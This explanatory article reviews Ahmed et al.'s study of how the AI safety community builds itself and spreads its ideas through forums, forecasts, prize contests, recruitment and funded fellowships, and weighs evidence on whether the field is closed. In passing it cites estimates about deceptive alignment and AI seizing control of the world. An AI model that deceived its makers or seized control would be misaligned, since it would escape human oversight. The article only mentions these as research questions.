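# Ahmed et al.'s study of how the AI safety field produces and spreads knowledge

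## The study and the idea of an epistemic culture

AI safety is a field of research and policy work aimed at preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, above all through systems that people can no longer control. It began in the early 2000s as a small community and now has its own funders, career advisers and research programmes. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an article by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, examines the people who built the field and how they arrive at what they claim to know. Ahmed et al. argue that several overlapping communities, interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk (explained below), have merged into one, which they call the "AI safety epistemic community". In their view, this community's moral convictions have fused with its claims to knowledge,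 so evaluating those claims requires understanding the culture behind them.

### How the study began

The five authors were colleagues at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, where the work started in 2022. Ahmed had come from the University of California, Berkeley. She told Justin Hendrix on the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that people interested in AI's far future used to turn up at the academic and industry events she went to there, and that they struck her as tightly clustered but not quite mainstream. The money changed in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through a grant-making body, the FTX Future Fund.

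Ahmed wanted to know what such sums would do for a group that was already close-knit and well placed to have influence. She was equally curious about recipients outside the group. Some were computer science professors who used a grant to buy out a semester's teaching and, by her account, never looked into the ideas behind the funding.

Ahmed recalls asking her co-authors why the study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. The answer was that they would at least understand how AI hype cycles work and what people will build a career on during one. FTX went bankrupt and the Future Fund closed, but the community kept growing. Ahmed calls the research "almost like writing a contemporary history of this moment". In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she described another route into the subject. Her earlier work was on technology in China, and she had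 watched the story of a US–China race for AI turn into one about a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most tasks. The two accounts are compatible, but the Bankman-Fried one explains the timing.

The study came out as a preprint in November 2023, titled "Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety", and *Whose Safety?* (2026) still cites it under that title. The online journal First Monday published the article on 14 April 2024, with "epistemic culture" replacing "epistemic community" in the title. It was part of a special issue, *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), whose contributors reviewed one another's papers.

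In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) present the issue's thesis that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. In another contribution, Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres trace the pursuit of AGI back to eugenics. Ahmed and her colleagues have a more descriptive aim. They ask what social, intellectual and organizational practices the AI safety epistemic community uses to develop and maintain itself. This question assumes a single community, so their evidence needs to show that it is one, as well as how it keeps going.

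### Two borrowed concepts

The term "epistemic community" comes from the study of international politics. Peter Haas gave it its standard meaning in 1992, when he was trying to explain how experts sometimes persuade governments to change course on technical matters. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), an earlier attempt to apply the idea to AI, quotes the core of the standard definition: "professionals with recognised expertise and competence in a particular domain", who also have an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Haas added that the members agree on what is good, what causes what, how to tell a valid claim from an invalid one, and a policy goal that their knowledge should serve.

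The nuclear scientists and strategists behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are a well-known case. They wanted to avoid nuclear war, and they believed that if one superpower built missile defences, the other would respond by building more missiles. They debated this using shared tools of strategic analysis and wanted a treaty to limit the defences. Their combination of expertise and a shared policy goal set them apart from a lobby, which might have lacked the expertise, and from a university department, which might have had no policy goal.

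The term "epistemic culture" comes from the sociology of science. In her 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures*, Karin Knorr Cetina used it for the arrangements and mechanisms that make up "how we know what we know" in a given field. She spent years observing particle physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, and molecular biologists in the laboratory, and found that the two groups produced knowledge in very different ways.

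The physicists worked in collaborations of hundreds, on experiments that took many years, and their papers named the whole collaboration. They could study particles only through the traces left in a detector, so they put much of their effort into understanding the detector, its errors and the background noise. The biologists worked in small laboratories, each person largely on their own project, with material they could hold, cut and grow. When a procedure failed, they would often change something and try again without first working out what had gone wrong. This worked well enough for the biologists, but it would not have worked for physicists trying to fix a detector.

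Haas's concept defines a group by its members' beliefs and goals, while Knorr Cetina's describes how a field turns work into accepted knowledge. She could describe the physicists without asking what they wanted from a government. Every working science has an epistemic culture, so saying that AI safety has one is not a criticism of the field.

Ahmed and colleagues use a shorter definition than either. Citing a 2022 paper by Schopmans, they define an epistemic community as "a community with clearly-defined shared values and methods of knowledge production". The shared values come from Haas. The methods correspond roughly to his shared tests of validity, but they also draw on Knorr Cetina's concept, because Ahmed and colleagues look for them in everyday practice: in web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The definition omits two of Haas's requirements,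 recognised expertise and a common policy goal. Policy is still part of the study, whose stated interest is how the community has translated shared moral claims into technical solutions and recommendations to governments.

Leaving recognised expertise out of the definition makes sense here, because critics dispute whether outsiders should treat these people as experts, and the community includes students and volunteers who post research on web forums without peer review. But the looser definition is also much easier to satisfy. A school of economists would meet it, and so would many religious orders. The article's claim therefore depends on whether the overlapping communities form what Ahmed and her colleagues call "one coherent" epistemic community. Analysts have some choice in where to draw the boundary. *Activism by the AI Community* had drawn it around AI researchers in general, including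 those who collected data on biased systems, whom Ahmed and her colleagues place in a separate group.

### The ideas that the community shares

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. On the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that philosophy graduate students at Oxford and Cambridge founded it, drawing on utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. One early idea was "earning to give", which meant taking the best-paid job you could get and donating a tenth of your income, then gradually more. The podcast's hosts give deworming as an example of the reasoning. Treating parasites in Kenya may do more for schooling than spending money on schools, because sick children cannot learn.

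Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The case for it rests largely on numbers, as even a hostile summary in BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) shows. If humanity's survival would mean a thousand future people for every person alive now, then raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth, in expectation, ten times the present population in future lives. By this reasoning, very little that anyone does for people alive today can matter as much. Critics reply that the figure of a thousand is a guess and that nobody can measure a one-point change in the chance of survival.

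An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Under the second half of that definition, a comfortable world that had permanently lost the chance of a far better future could count as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, object that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to one group's idea of what is valuable. They would rather study how extinction and global catastrophe might happen, and keep the ethics of extinction as a separate subject.

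"AI safety" is the hardest of these terms to define, because people use it for both a goal and a community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simplest definition by goal, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it tries to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. That definition includes a study of racial bias in face recognition. They find it appealing but at odds with how many AI safety researchers and organizations talk. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, likewise uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent and mitigate harm from AI, and keeps "AI alignment" for one technical problem within it, making highly capable systems pursue acceptable goals even under the worst conditions. Ahmed and her colleagues are writing about the community. Ahmed points out that people had worked on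 bias and wrongful arrests for many years before a community took the name "AI safety".

Ahmed et al. attribute the way these ideas came together partly to reasoning and partly to social factors. The reasoning is that if you want to do the most good, and most of the people you could help have not been born, then the worst thing that could happen is an event that stops them from ever living. If advanced AI is the most likely such event, the best thing you can do with your career is work on AI. On the social side, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about machines more intelligent than humans at about the time effective altruism was forming. His *Superintelligence* (2014) joined a small canon with Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and the books of William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's leading thinkers. The article opens with an imagined computer science student who finds such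 books through a campus group, starts reading the forums, and ends up building language models at a technology company. Bankman-Fried's money arrived later, and within a year newspapers and legislators on both sides of the Atlantic were discussing AI as a threat to human existence.

This is plausible as history, but a person can start at any step in the reasoning. Someone who thinks AI might kill people now alive can be alarmed without believing in longtermism. Not everyone Ahmed has interviewed identifies as an effective altruist or believes in longtermism.

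### What the authors examined

Ahmed and colleagues describe their work as an analysis of the community's "landscape". Ahmed told Overthink that they began with the FTX Future Fund, as a guide to who does AI safety work, and with 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career-advice organization whose job board sorts openings by cause. From there they noted which disciplines people came from (computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some philosophy and physics) and what those people had read. Most of the material from the four sites is public: forum posts, career guides, forecasts, papers and contest announcements.

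"Landscape analysis", the authors' own description, is a safer name for the First Monday article than "ethnography", which probably claims too much. A reader might take the article for an ethnography because UCLA DataX calls Ahmed a "careful ethnographer". Ethnography normally means that a researcher has spent a long time among the people described, watching them and talking to them, as Knorr Cetina did at CERN. The label does suit Ahmed herself. She takes as a model Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who studied the builders of AI expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s and asked what they thought they were doing when they did AI. Ahmed has also interviewed people in the field, most of whom she found "very earnest". But the Princeton group had two projects under way. Princeton CITP's notice of a talk by Ahmed lists research on the epistemic culture of AI safety and, as a separate collaboration,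 research on the work practices of people in AI alignment. Ahmed describes a study in which the team asked people what it means to work on alignment and how they know they are making progress. That is plainly the alignment project, and her interviews most likely belong to it. Still, researchers who read a forum closely for long enough do something that ethnographers of online life would recognize.

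The label matters because it affects how much the evidence can support. Public documents are good evidence of what a community funds, recommends and rewards, but much weaker evidence of what its members believe. People wearing effective altruism merchandise have told Ahmed that they don't agree with all the ideas but really like the community.

Ahmed et al. also limit their subject deliberately. They leave out parallel communities, chiefly the researchers, advocates and activists whom others group together as "AI ethics" and who concentrate on well-documented present harms such as discrimination. They do discuss public criticism of AI safety, and they acknowledge that people often set the two groups against each other, an opposition that Ahmed says has never made sense to her. They wanted to describe one community in detail, which is reasonable for a first survey. But this leaves them without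 the kind of comparison that made Knorr Cetina's method work, since her physicists looked peculiar only because she had put biologists next to them. Without a comparison, readers can't tell which of the AI safety community's habits are its own and which it shares with the rest of computer science. Posting papers before peer review, for instance, is normal across machine learning.

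## Four places where the field makes and spreads its ideas

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and her colleagues call the community's practices at the four sites "mutually reinforcing", meaning that recruiting people and producing knowledge help each other.

### Forums and career advice

Much of the field's discussion takes place on three linked websites: LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the AI Alignment Forum. Posts appear without peer review, and readers then vote on them and debate them in the comments. Ahmed told Overthink that a sense of urgency leads people to build on one another's unreviewed work very quickly.

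A thread under a 2022 announcement by the FTX Future Fund is a fair example of how the field spreads ideas. The fund had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20 per cent, and someone asked whether anything already published should have changed that estimate. One commenter pointed to an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo on what people could do with a trillion times more computing power, and thought it justified at least 50 per cent. Another agreed, adding that models that write code could test their own output and so would not run short of training data. The idea about code was good, and AI companies have since trained models in much this way. But votes from like-minded readers don't filter ideas well, so a bad idea could have spread just as fast.

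Career advice turns the discussion into jobs. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by importance (how much good would solving this do?), tractability (how far would extra effort get?) and neglectedness (how few people are already on it?). Effective altruists often write the test as three fractions multiplied together:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

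The middle terms cancel, so the three scores can stand in for the one quantity that donors and job-seekers want. The last fraction has a large effect on the result. An extra million dollars increases a $10 million budget by 10 per cent, but a billion-dollar budget by only 0.1 per cent. If the two problems are equally important and tractable, the money does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

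Early AI safety scored well on this test. The possible loss was enormous, the problem looked tractable enough to try, and hardly anyone worked on it. Ahmed summarises the reasoning as saying that everybody was working on ethics and nobody on safety from existential risk. She now describes a "flip" in which the field has received so much money that it is no longer neglected, and she asks what the community will do with its power.

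She is right that the old argument needs redoing, but neglectedness is a matter of degree, and a defender can say that safety spending is still small compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable. People now also apply the idea to particular activities within the field. Asya, a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes university groups and workshops for young people as still extremely neglected relative to what they have achieved. The original reasoning was weaker in how it defined the problem. If "safety" had included the people working on wrongful arrests and biased hiring software, the field would have looked much less neglected.

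### Forecasts

The importance score depends on an estimate of how likely disaster is. Humans have never gone extinct, so there is no past rate to base this estimate on, and the field uses forecasts instead. Someone asks a group of people how likely an event is by a given date and publishes the median answer, which anyone can then cite.

The meaning of such a number varies. In the FAQ to its 2022 announcement, the Future Fund described its own probabilities as fair betting odds and said they did not rest on detailed published models backed by strong empirical regularities. On this view, a person who gives an event a 15 per cent chance should be roughly indifferent between buying and selling, for $15, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. This is a respectable theory of probability with a long literature, but it makes the figure a report of someone's state of mind, and other people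 tend to drop that qualification when they repeat the figure.

Some forecasters want their probabilities to be widely known. *The near term potential of AI forecasting*, a LessWrong post, sets the goal of "publicly-prominent, hard-to-disagree-with probabilities", on the grounds that inconvenient information is harder to avoid when it is public. It also demands a very high standard of visible reasoning behind them. Ahmed, who is more suspicious, describes a community that has founded its own polling organizations, which produce statistics on how many people think AI will kill us all, and then passes those statistics to journalists and policymakers. She thinks the community is using polls and think tanks as their designers intended, and doesn't call this a distortion.

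Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers are an example of how the field makes and spreads its ideas. The typical respondent has put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at around 5 per cent. Grace's *Media* page lists more than a hundred press appearances by her or her work, among them a 2025 article in The Times headlined "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity". The headline exaggerates a result that is already alarming. Still, Grace surveys people who publish at the main machine learning conferences, and most of them have no tie to effective altruism, so the estimate isn't simply the community's own opinion.

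According to Hendrix, US Senator Chuck Schumer asked each guest at one of his AI forums for their "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Some forecasters are now AI bots. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses from the prediction platform Metaculus, found that these bots come close to the accuracy of the platform's combined human forecast, though professional forecasters are still more accurate.

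### Research

Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who goes to the forums in her spare time to read papers about making language models safer. Much technical safety work also goes to ordinary machine learning conferences, where anonymous reviewers judge it, and some appears only on a company's or institute's own website. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, leaving behind academia's burdens and perhaps some of its strengths.

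Ahmed argues that the AI safety community defines safety so loosely that it is hard to say what would count as success, or what measurement would show that a system has become safer. Engineers can say what makes a plane safe because they know what the plane is for and where it will fly. Her example from AI is watermarking, which hides a signal in a chatbot's text so that people can detect it. She considers it a valuable fix for a limited problem and doubts that it needs to be presented as part of saving humanity. Even a watermark that works perfectly leaves open the larger question of what makes an AI system safe. Ahmed has interviewed alignment researchers about this problem, and the Science & Justice Research Center (2025) at the University of California, Santa Cruz, announced a talk on the preliminary findings that May.

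The more philosophical research instead produces arguments that change an informed reader's probability estimates. Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, breaks the danger into premises and puts a probability on each. When Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund explained his own estimates, he called Carlsmith's "pretty reasonable". He said he cited Open Philanthropy's reports so heavily because he thought they were great work and he was familiar with them. So research from one funder, Open Philanthropy, supported the estimates of another, the Future Fund, which then offered money to anyone who could change them.

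### Prizes

The Future Fund announced its AI Worldview Prize in September 2022, with awards from $15,000 to $1.5 million. The fund gave its current view on three questions and set thresholds on either side of each view.

| Question | Future Fund's view | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, will loss of control over it cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential? | 15% | 7% | 35% |
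| Will people develop AGI by the start of 2043? | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Will people develop AGI by the start of 2100? | 60% | 30% | none |

The fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved one of these figures to a set threshold, and more for a larger move. It thought others had examined its assumptions too little, and said that a mistake in them would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. It conceded that entrants might doubt whether people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on the area would admit an error. As a check, it arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-range forecasts, to look independently for entries that deserved a prize but had not won one.

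A footnote made clear that the probabilities to be changed were Beckstead's own. After FTX went bankrupt that November, Beckstead added a note saying that payment now seemed very unlikely, and the money was never paid.

Open Philanthropy (2023) took over the idea with $225,000 for six winners, less than a sixth of the Future Fund's top prize. It kept two of the questions, AGI by 2043 and catastrophe given AGI by 2070, and dropped the numerical thresholds. An essay could win by clarifying a concept, even if it changed no judge's estimate. The judges were all Open Philanthropy employees, but their estimates varied widely, from about 10 to 45 per cent on the first question and from about 5 to 50 per cent on the second.

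Schukraft reported 135 submissions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. At least four of the six winning essays were arguments against some part of the case for alarm. One of the two top prizes, $50,000 each, went to three economists who argued that investors don't expect transformative AI within 30 years, because long-term interest rates would be higher if they did. The other went to Quintin Pope, who criticized an analogy between AI training and human evolution. David Wheaton won $37,500 for an essay in which he put the chance of deceptive alignment (an AI that pretends to share its makers' goals) below 1 per cent by default. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which superforecasters were much less worried about AI than the experts, and called the results the best recent challenge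 to its worldview.

The Future Fund offered substantial prize money for disagreement, which few charities do, but its questions excluded some important kinds of disagreement. A commenter on the fund's announcement noticed that entrants could not win by proving that AI was as important as the fund believed but another cause was even more important. They also could not win by showing that the fund was right about the danger but wrong about what to do. Beckstead confirmed this and said he had wanted to start with something he could judge cleanly.

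The philosopher David Thorstad questioned Open Philanthropy's choice of judges for its prize. He wrote that a foundation offering a prize to advance a science would normally put one or two of its own people on the panel and fill the rest with outside experts, and that a panel of insiders would mostly confirm what the group already thought. A staff member replied that they shared the worry about groupthink and expected most entries to come from people with Open Philanthropy's basic outlook. But they said the prize was meant to update Open Philanthropy's thinking, which outsiders would find harder to represent.

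The reply is sound if the contest was a way of getting advice, but it would be a poor defence of the contest as a test of whether the worldview is true. Entrants could dispute the answers much more freely than the questions, and Schukraft's announcement mentions no grant that changed because of the contest.

### From the student group to the company

The prize rules also show how closely these places are connected. The prize aimed to change a forecast, and the Future Fund asked entrants to publish on one of the three forums. It promised to link from the EA Forum to anything that appeared elsewhere. The superforecasters would review a selection of entries that were highly upvoted on the forums or nominated.

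Ahmed and colleagues also describe these connections through the experience of an undergraduate. Her student group leads her to the forums, and the forums lead her to a job at a technology company, where she keeps reading the forums' papers. She notices only then that the community behind her main decisions is influencing governments and the press.

Real people have followed a very similar path. Asya describes Gabe, who got a copy of *The Precipice* as a Harvard freshman and joined the seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He then attended a long workshop in California and a research bootcamp, interned at the safety organization Redwood Research, directed Harvard's AI safety group, and ended up at OpenAI. Asya chose such stories to show that recruitment works, but they don't all fit the pattern. Max, another of her examples, decided in high school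 that human-level AI was coming and that it mattered to get it right, without knowing that anyone worked on the problem. The community gave him colleagues and a job but didn't have to persuade him.

### Universities, Congress and newsrooms

Funding spreads the field's ideas to people who never joined a reading group, for example through the Future Fund's course buyouts for professors. Ahmed et al. also describe a pool of about $20 million that the community's backers helped create at the National Science Foundation, which brought safety research into the ordinary system of American science funding.

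In Washington, the field spreads its ideas through fellowships that pay for people to work in congressional offices. Jacob Metcalf, an editor of the First Monday special issue, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on them, and wondered which other views they crowd out. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, cites Politico's 2023 report that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had "effectively created", had paid for fellows working on AI in Democratic senators' offices.

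Ahmed later told UCLA DataX that philanthropists pay to place fellows in major newsrooms and that some of these fellows arrive with "AI safety-informed ideological priors". She said this raises a concern about laundering an ideology through the press. She added that roughly a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. Her co-author Klaudia Jaźwińska increasingly believes, based on their joint research, that this misrepresents the wider field.

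The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose backers include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, counts 25 placements at outlets such as Bloomberg, The Guardian and TIME. *The case for journalism on AI*, a post on the EA Forum, recommends the profession as an "important yet neglected" way to steer AI, applying the same test that 80,000 Hours uses. The centre's own advertisements give some support to Ahmed's point about prior views. For the 2025 fellowship, it wanted applicants "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* used more neutral wording, seeking people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence".

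Laundering is a stronger charge, and there is little evidence for it. Tarbell told Tani that it never directs coverage, and people at several host newsrooms said that the fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Tani credits the fellows with scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Even the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a hostile piece, found fellows who had written about AI's benefits. But a funder that never directs stories can still influence coverage through its choice of reporters. Showing an effect would require comparing the fellows' coverage with that of colleagues on the same beat.

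Jaźwińska would be well placed to do it. She leads a project on technology platforms and publishers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Klaudia Jaźwińska*. But the titles of her work in the Tow Center's *Publications* for 2025 and 2026 concern AI search, licensing deals and the ties between news outlets and prediction markets, not safety money in newsrooms.

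Technology companies have larger channels into the press than the AI safety field does. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) describes Google and Meta returning to deals with publishers while OpenAI pays for journalism initiatives. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that nearly 60 per cent of British articles on AI in 2018 were prompted by industry products or announcements. That figure predates ChatGPT, but 25 fellows can offset only a little of the industry's influence.

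### The case for recruiting

Field-builders defend all this with what they call the multiplier argument. Asya points out that if you take a little time from your own work to persuade an equally able friend to take up the same work for life, you nearly double your lifetime impact. If you give up a year of research to recruit and a recruit contributes forty years, you come out ahead with anything better than a one-in-forty chance of success, provided the friend is as good as you and would not have joined the field anyway.

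To show that people can be persuaded, Asya cites a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Sixty per cent named a programme that her team was funding among the four main influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. The survey is good evidence of how people now in the field got there, but much weaker evidence of how often recruitment succeeds, because it didn't cover students who came to a few meetings and then did something else. Asya admits she has no rigorous way to compare recruitment with direct work and relies on judgement. She is still confident that many new hires at safety organizations, including Anthropic's safety teams, could do more good by founding or helping to lead recruitment programmes.

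*Now what*, a LessWrong post by someone who has tried both research and field-building, refers to the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that if everyone recruits, nobody does the research. The author had met people who finished an introductory course expecting to become researchers, but found no way to continue. Conversations with more recent graduates suggested that this hadn't changed.

The post's other objection is that the recruits may come to think alike. It cites Scott Page's theorem that a crowd's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the spread of their guesses. If the truth is 10, guesses of 8 and 12 average out exactly right, while two guesses of 12 leave the crowd as wrong as its members. A pipeline that sends every newcomer to the same few mentors reduces the spread. Good mentors may also reduce the individual errors, so the theorem doesn't show whether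 the pipeline does harm overall, but it does show that fewer errors cancel out when recruits think alike.

The recruiters have plenty of money. Asya's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its 11 staff make up a third of Coefficient Giving's grant-making capacity on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism offered its 2026 fellows stipends of $60,000 to $80,000, and up to $110,000 for senior fellows. The previous maximum was $50,000. Yet philanthropists no longer dominate the field's funding as they did when Ahmed and her colleagues began. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces the grants and finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, the European Union and others set up institutes and programmes. It also finds that investors put about $268 million into safety start-ups, for which they expect a return.

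## Whether AI safety is one closed community

Critics of AI safety often conflate the claim that the field is one coherent community with the claim that it is closed to outsiders. A community can be coherent and still admit anyone, or exclude outsiders while its own members disagree. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the field is coherent. They describe communities that have merged and whose members have spread through companies, universities and policy organizations, which doesn't sound like a closed group. The claim that the field is closed comes mostly from other people and needs its own evidence.

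### Who counts as a member

Some people wearing effective altruism merchandise told Ahmed that they didn't really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. It is unclear whether such people are members of the AI safety epistemic community.

The study defines the community by shared values as well as shared methods of producing knowledge, so someone who doesn't hold those values would seem to fall outside it. But if that person works on alignment, reads the forums every day and found their job through 80,000 Hours, any survey of forums, job boards and prizes would count them, because those sources record who takes part, not what they believe. The definition and the evidence therefore cover somewhat different groups. Ahmed said on Overthink that many people want somewhere to discuss these ideas and be taken seriously, and that later arrivals have different motives from the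 early ones. Her explanation is a convincing description of a social scene, but it is hard to reconcile with "clearly-defined shared values".

The case isn't decisive, because people often reject a label while holding most of the beliefs behind it. Someone can dislike being called an effective altruist and still think preventing an AI catastrophe is the most important work in the world, so a researcher would have to ask people what they believe.

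Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field by its aim of reducing harm from AI. On this broad definition, an engineer who fixes a biased hiring tool is doing AI safety, while an enthusiast who goes to every meeting but does no such work isn't. They contrast this with a "Catastrophic Conception", which restricts the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. As an example, they quote Ahmed et al.'s statement that AI safety practitioners are generally interested in "preventing catastrophic long-term events". They quote it accurately, but they read a sentence about what a group of people want as an account of a discipline.

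Their case for the broad definition is strong on the technical side. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because of the text it learned from, and much of the work on the two problems is the same. If safety means only preventing future catastrophes, researchers who experiment on today's models must also argue that their results will carry over to later ones, and those who bother to do so will mostly be people who already hold the catastrophic view. Two teams could then run the same experiment and only one would count as doing safety research. A field could plausibly become closed in this way without anyone intending it.

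One worry is that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would have to compete on its merits. That assumes people can agree on how to compare a wrongful arrest with a small reduction in the chance of extinction, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. Their argument is also about which concept people ought to use, so it can't refute Ahmed et al.'s account of who belongs to the field, since a funder could adopt the broad definition and still hire from the same reading groups.

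### Disagreement inside the field

The best evidence on what members believe comes from *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts that Euan McLean conducted for the safety organization FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them a standard list of questions: what the first human-level AI would look like, whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one, and what mistakes the movement had made. He found more opposition to the standard views than he expected.

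| View | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's language models | 7 | 4 |
| A misaligned AI could seize control of the world | 7 | 2 |
| Regulation is an important way to prevent catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering how a model works inside) is a top research priority | 6 | 2 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a mistake | 3 | 1 |

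The numbers are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview. Some of the dissent was substantial. Alex Turner argued that language models usually understand what people mean from a few words, so the old picture of AI as a literal-minded genie is outdated. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1 per cent and worried more about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at around 5 per cent.

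McLean chose his experts partly for their diversity of opinion, so some disagreement was guaranteed. Several of them criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early and influential safety organization, but he failed to get an interview with anyone from it. Everyone he approached already took AI seriously as an existential risk, so the interviews can't show how widely the field holds that belief. They do show that people who hold it can disagree about much else.

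Members of a coherent community can disagree about answers, as physicists do, but Ahmed and her colleagues' definition requires them to share methods. Nine of the 17 thought the field had relied too much on long theoretical arguments, such as those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical research, arguing that there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. But even he thought the best work was now empirical, so the field may have been moving from one shared method to another.

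The sharpest disagreements are about the AI companies. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, but five of McLean's experts thought it was probably bad that the three companies exist. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. In a comment on Transformer's article, a reader who runs an AI safety programme accused the researchers who left OpenAI for Anthropic of making society less safe by building ever larger models while implying that they could make those models safe.

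Some members think that others are causing the danger, so it is hard to say that the community has a common policy goal. The study's shorter definition doesn't require one, so its claim still holds, but in a weaker form than "one coherent" community suggests. The members share forums, funders and a central question, but they have no common plan and share values only at a very general level.

### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

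AI ethics researchers work on problems close to those of AI safety, so whether the two groups collaborate is a good test of how closed the safety community is. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how often they write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. They labelled authors the same way, by combining the scores of all their papers.

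Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two people in the same camp. It came out at 83.1 per cent. They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors leading from safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors carried 58 per cent of these chains, and the best-connected 5 per cent carried 88 per cent. (The abstract attributes the latter figure to papers, but the results are for authors.)

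Both findings look worse than they are. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaboration between people who work exclusively on one side, but this can't be right under their own labels. Co-authors share at least one paper, so one can't be purely safety and the other purely ethics. Homophily among pure authors would therefore be 100 per cent by definition. The calculation must have used looser categories, perhaps by assigning each mixed author to the nearer side.

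Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent were mixed. Not all of them work across groups, since a single stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed. But the labels and the co-authorship links come from the same papers, which tends to give co-authors similar labels and so raises homophily even if nobody avoids working with people from other groups.

A few bridging authors would connect the two groups almost as much if these researchers were divided at random. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, and the top 1 per cent still carried 52.9 per cent of the chains, while the top 5 per cent carried 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the ordinary pattern of scientific collaboration, in which a few people have a great many co-authors.

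A less dramatic result is better evidence of a gap. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random, so the separation is real but moderate.

Co-authorship shows who works together, but not who reads, cites or argues with whom, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. A low rate also doesn't prove that anyone was excluded, since researchers with different specialties, such as frogs and yeast, seldom write papers together anyway. Judging whether the gap is unusual would require the same measurement for another pair of neighbouring fields. The choice of conferences could also bias the result in either direction. It leaves out forum posts and preprints, where the most inward-looking safety researchers publish, and it probably includes many machine learning researchers who have never looked at LessWrong.

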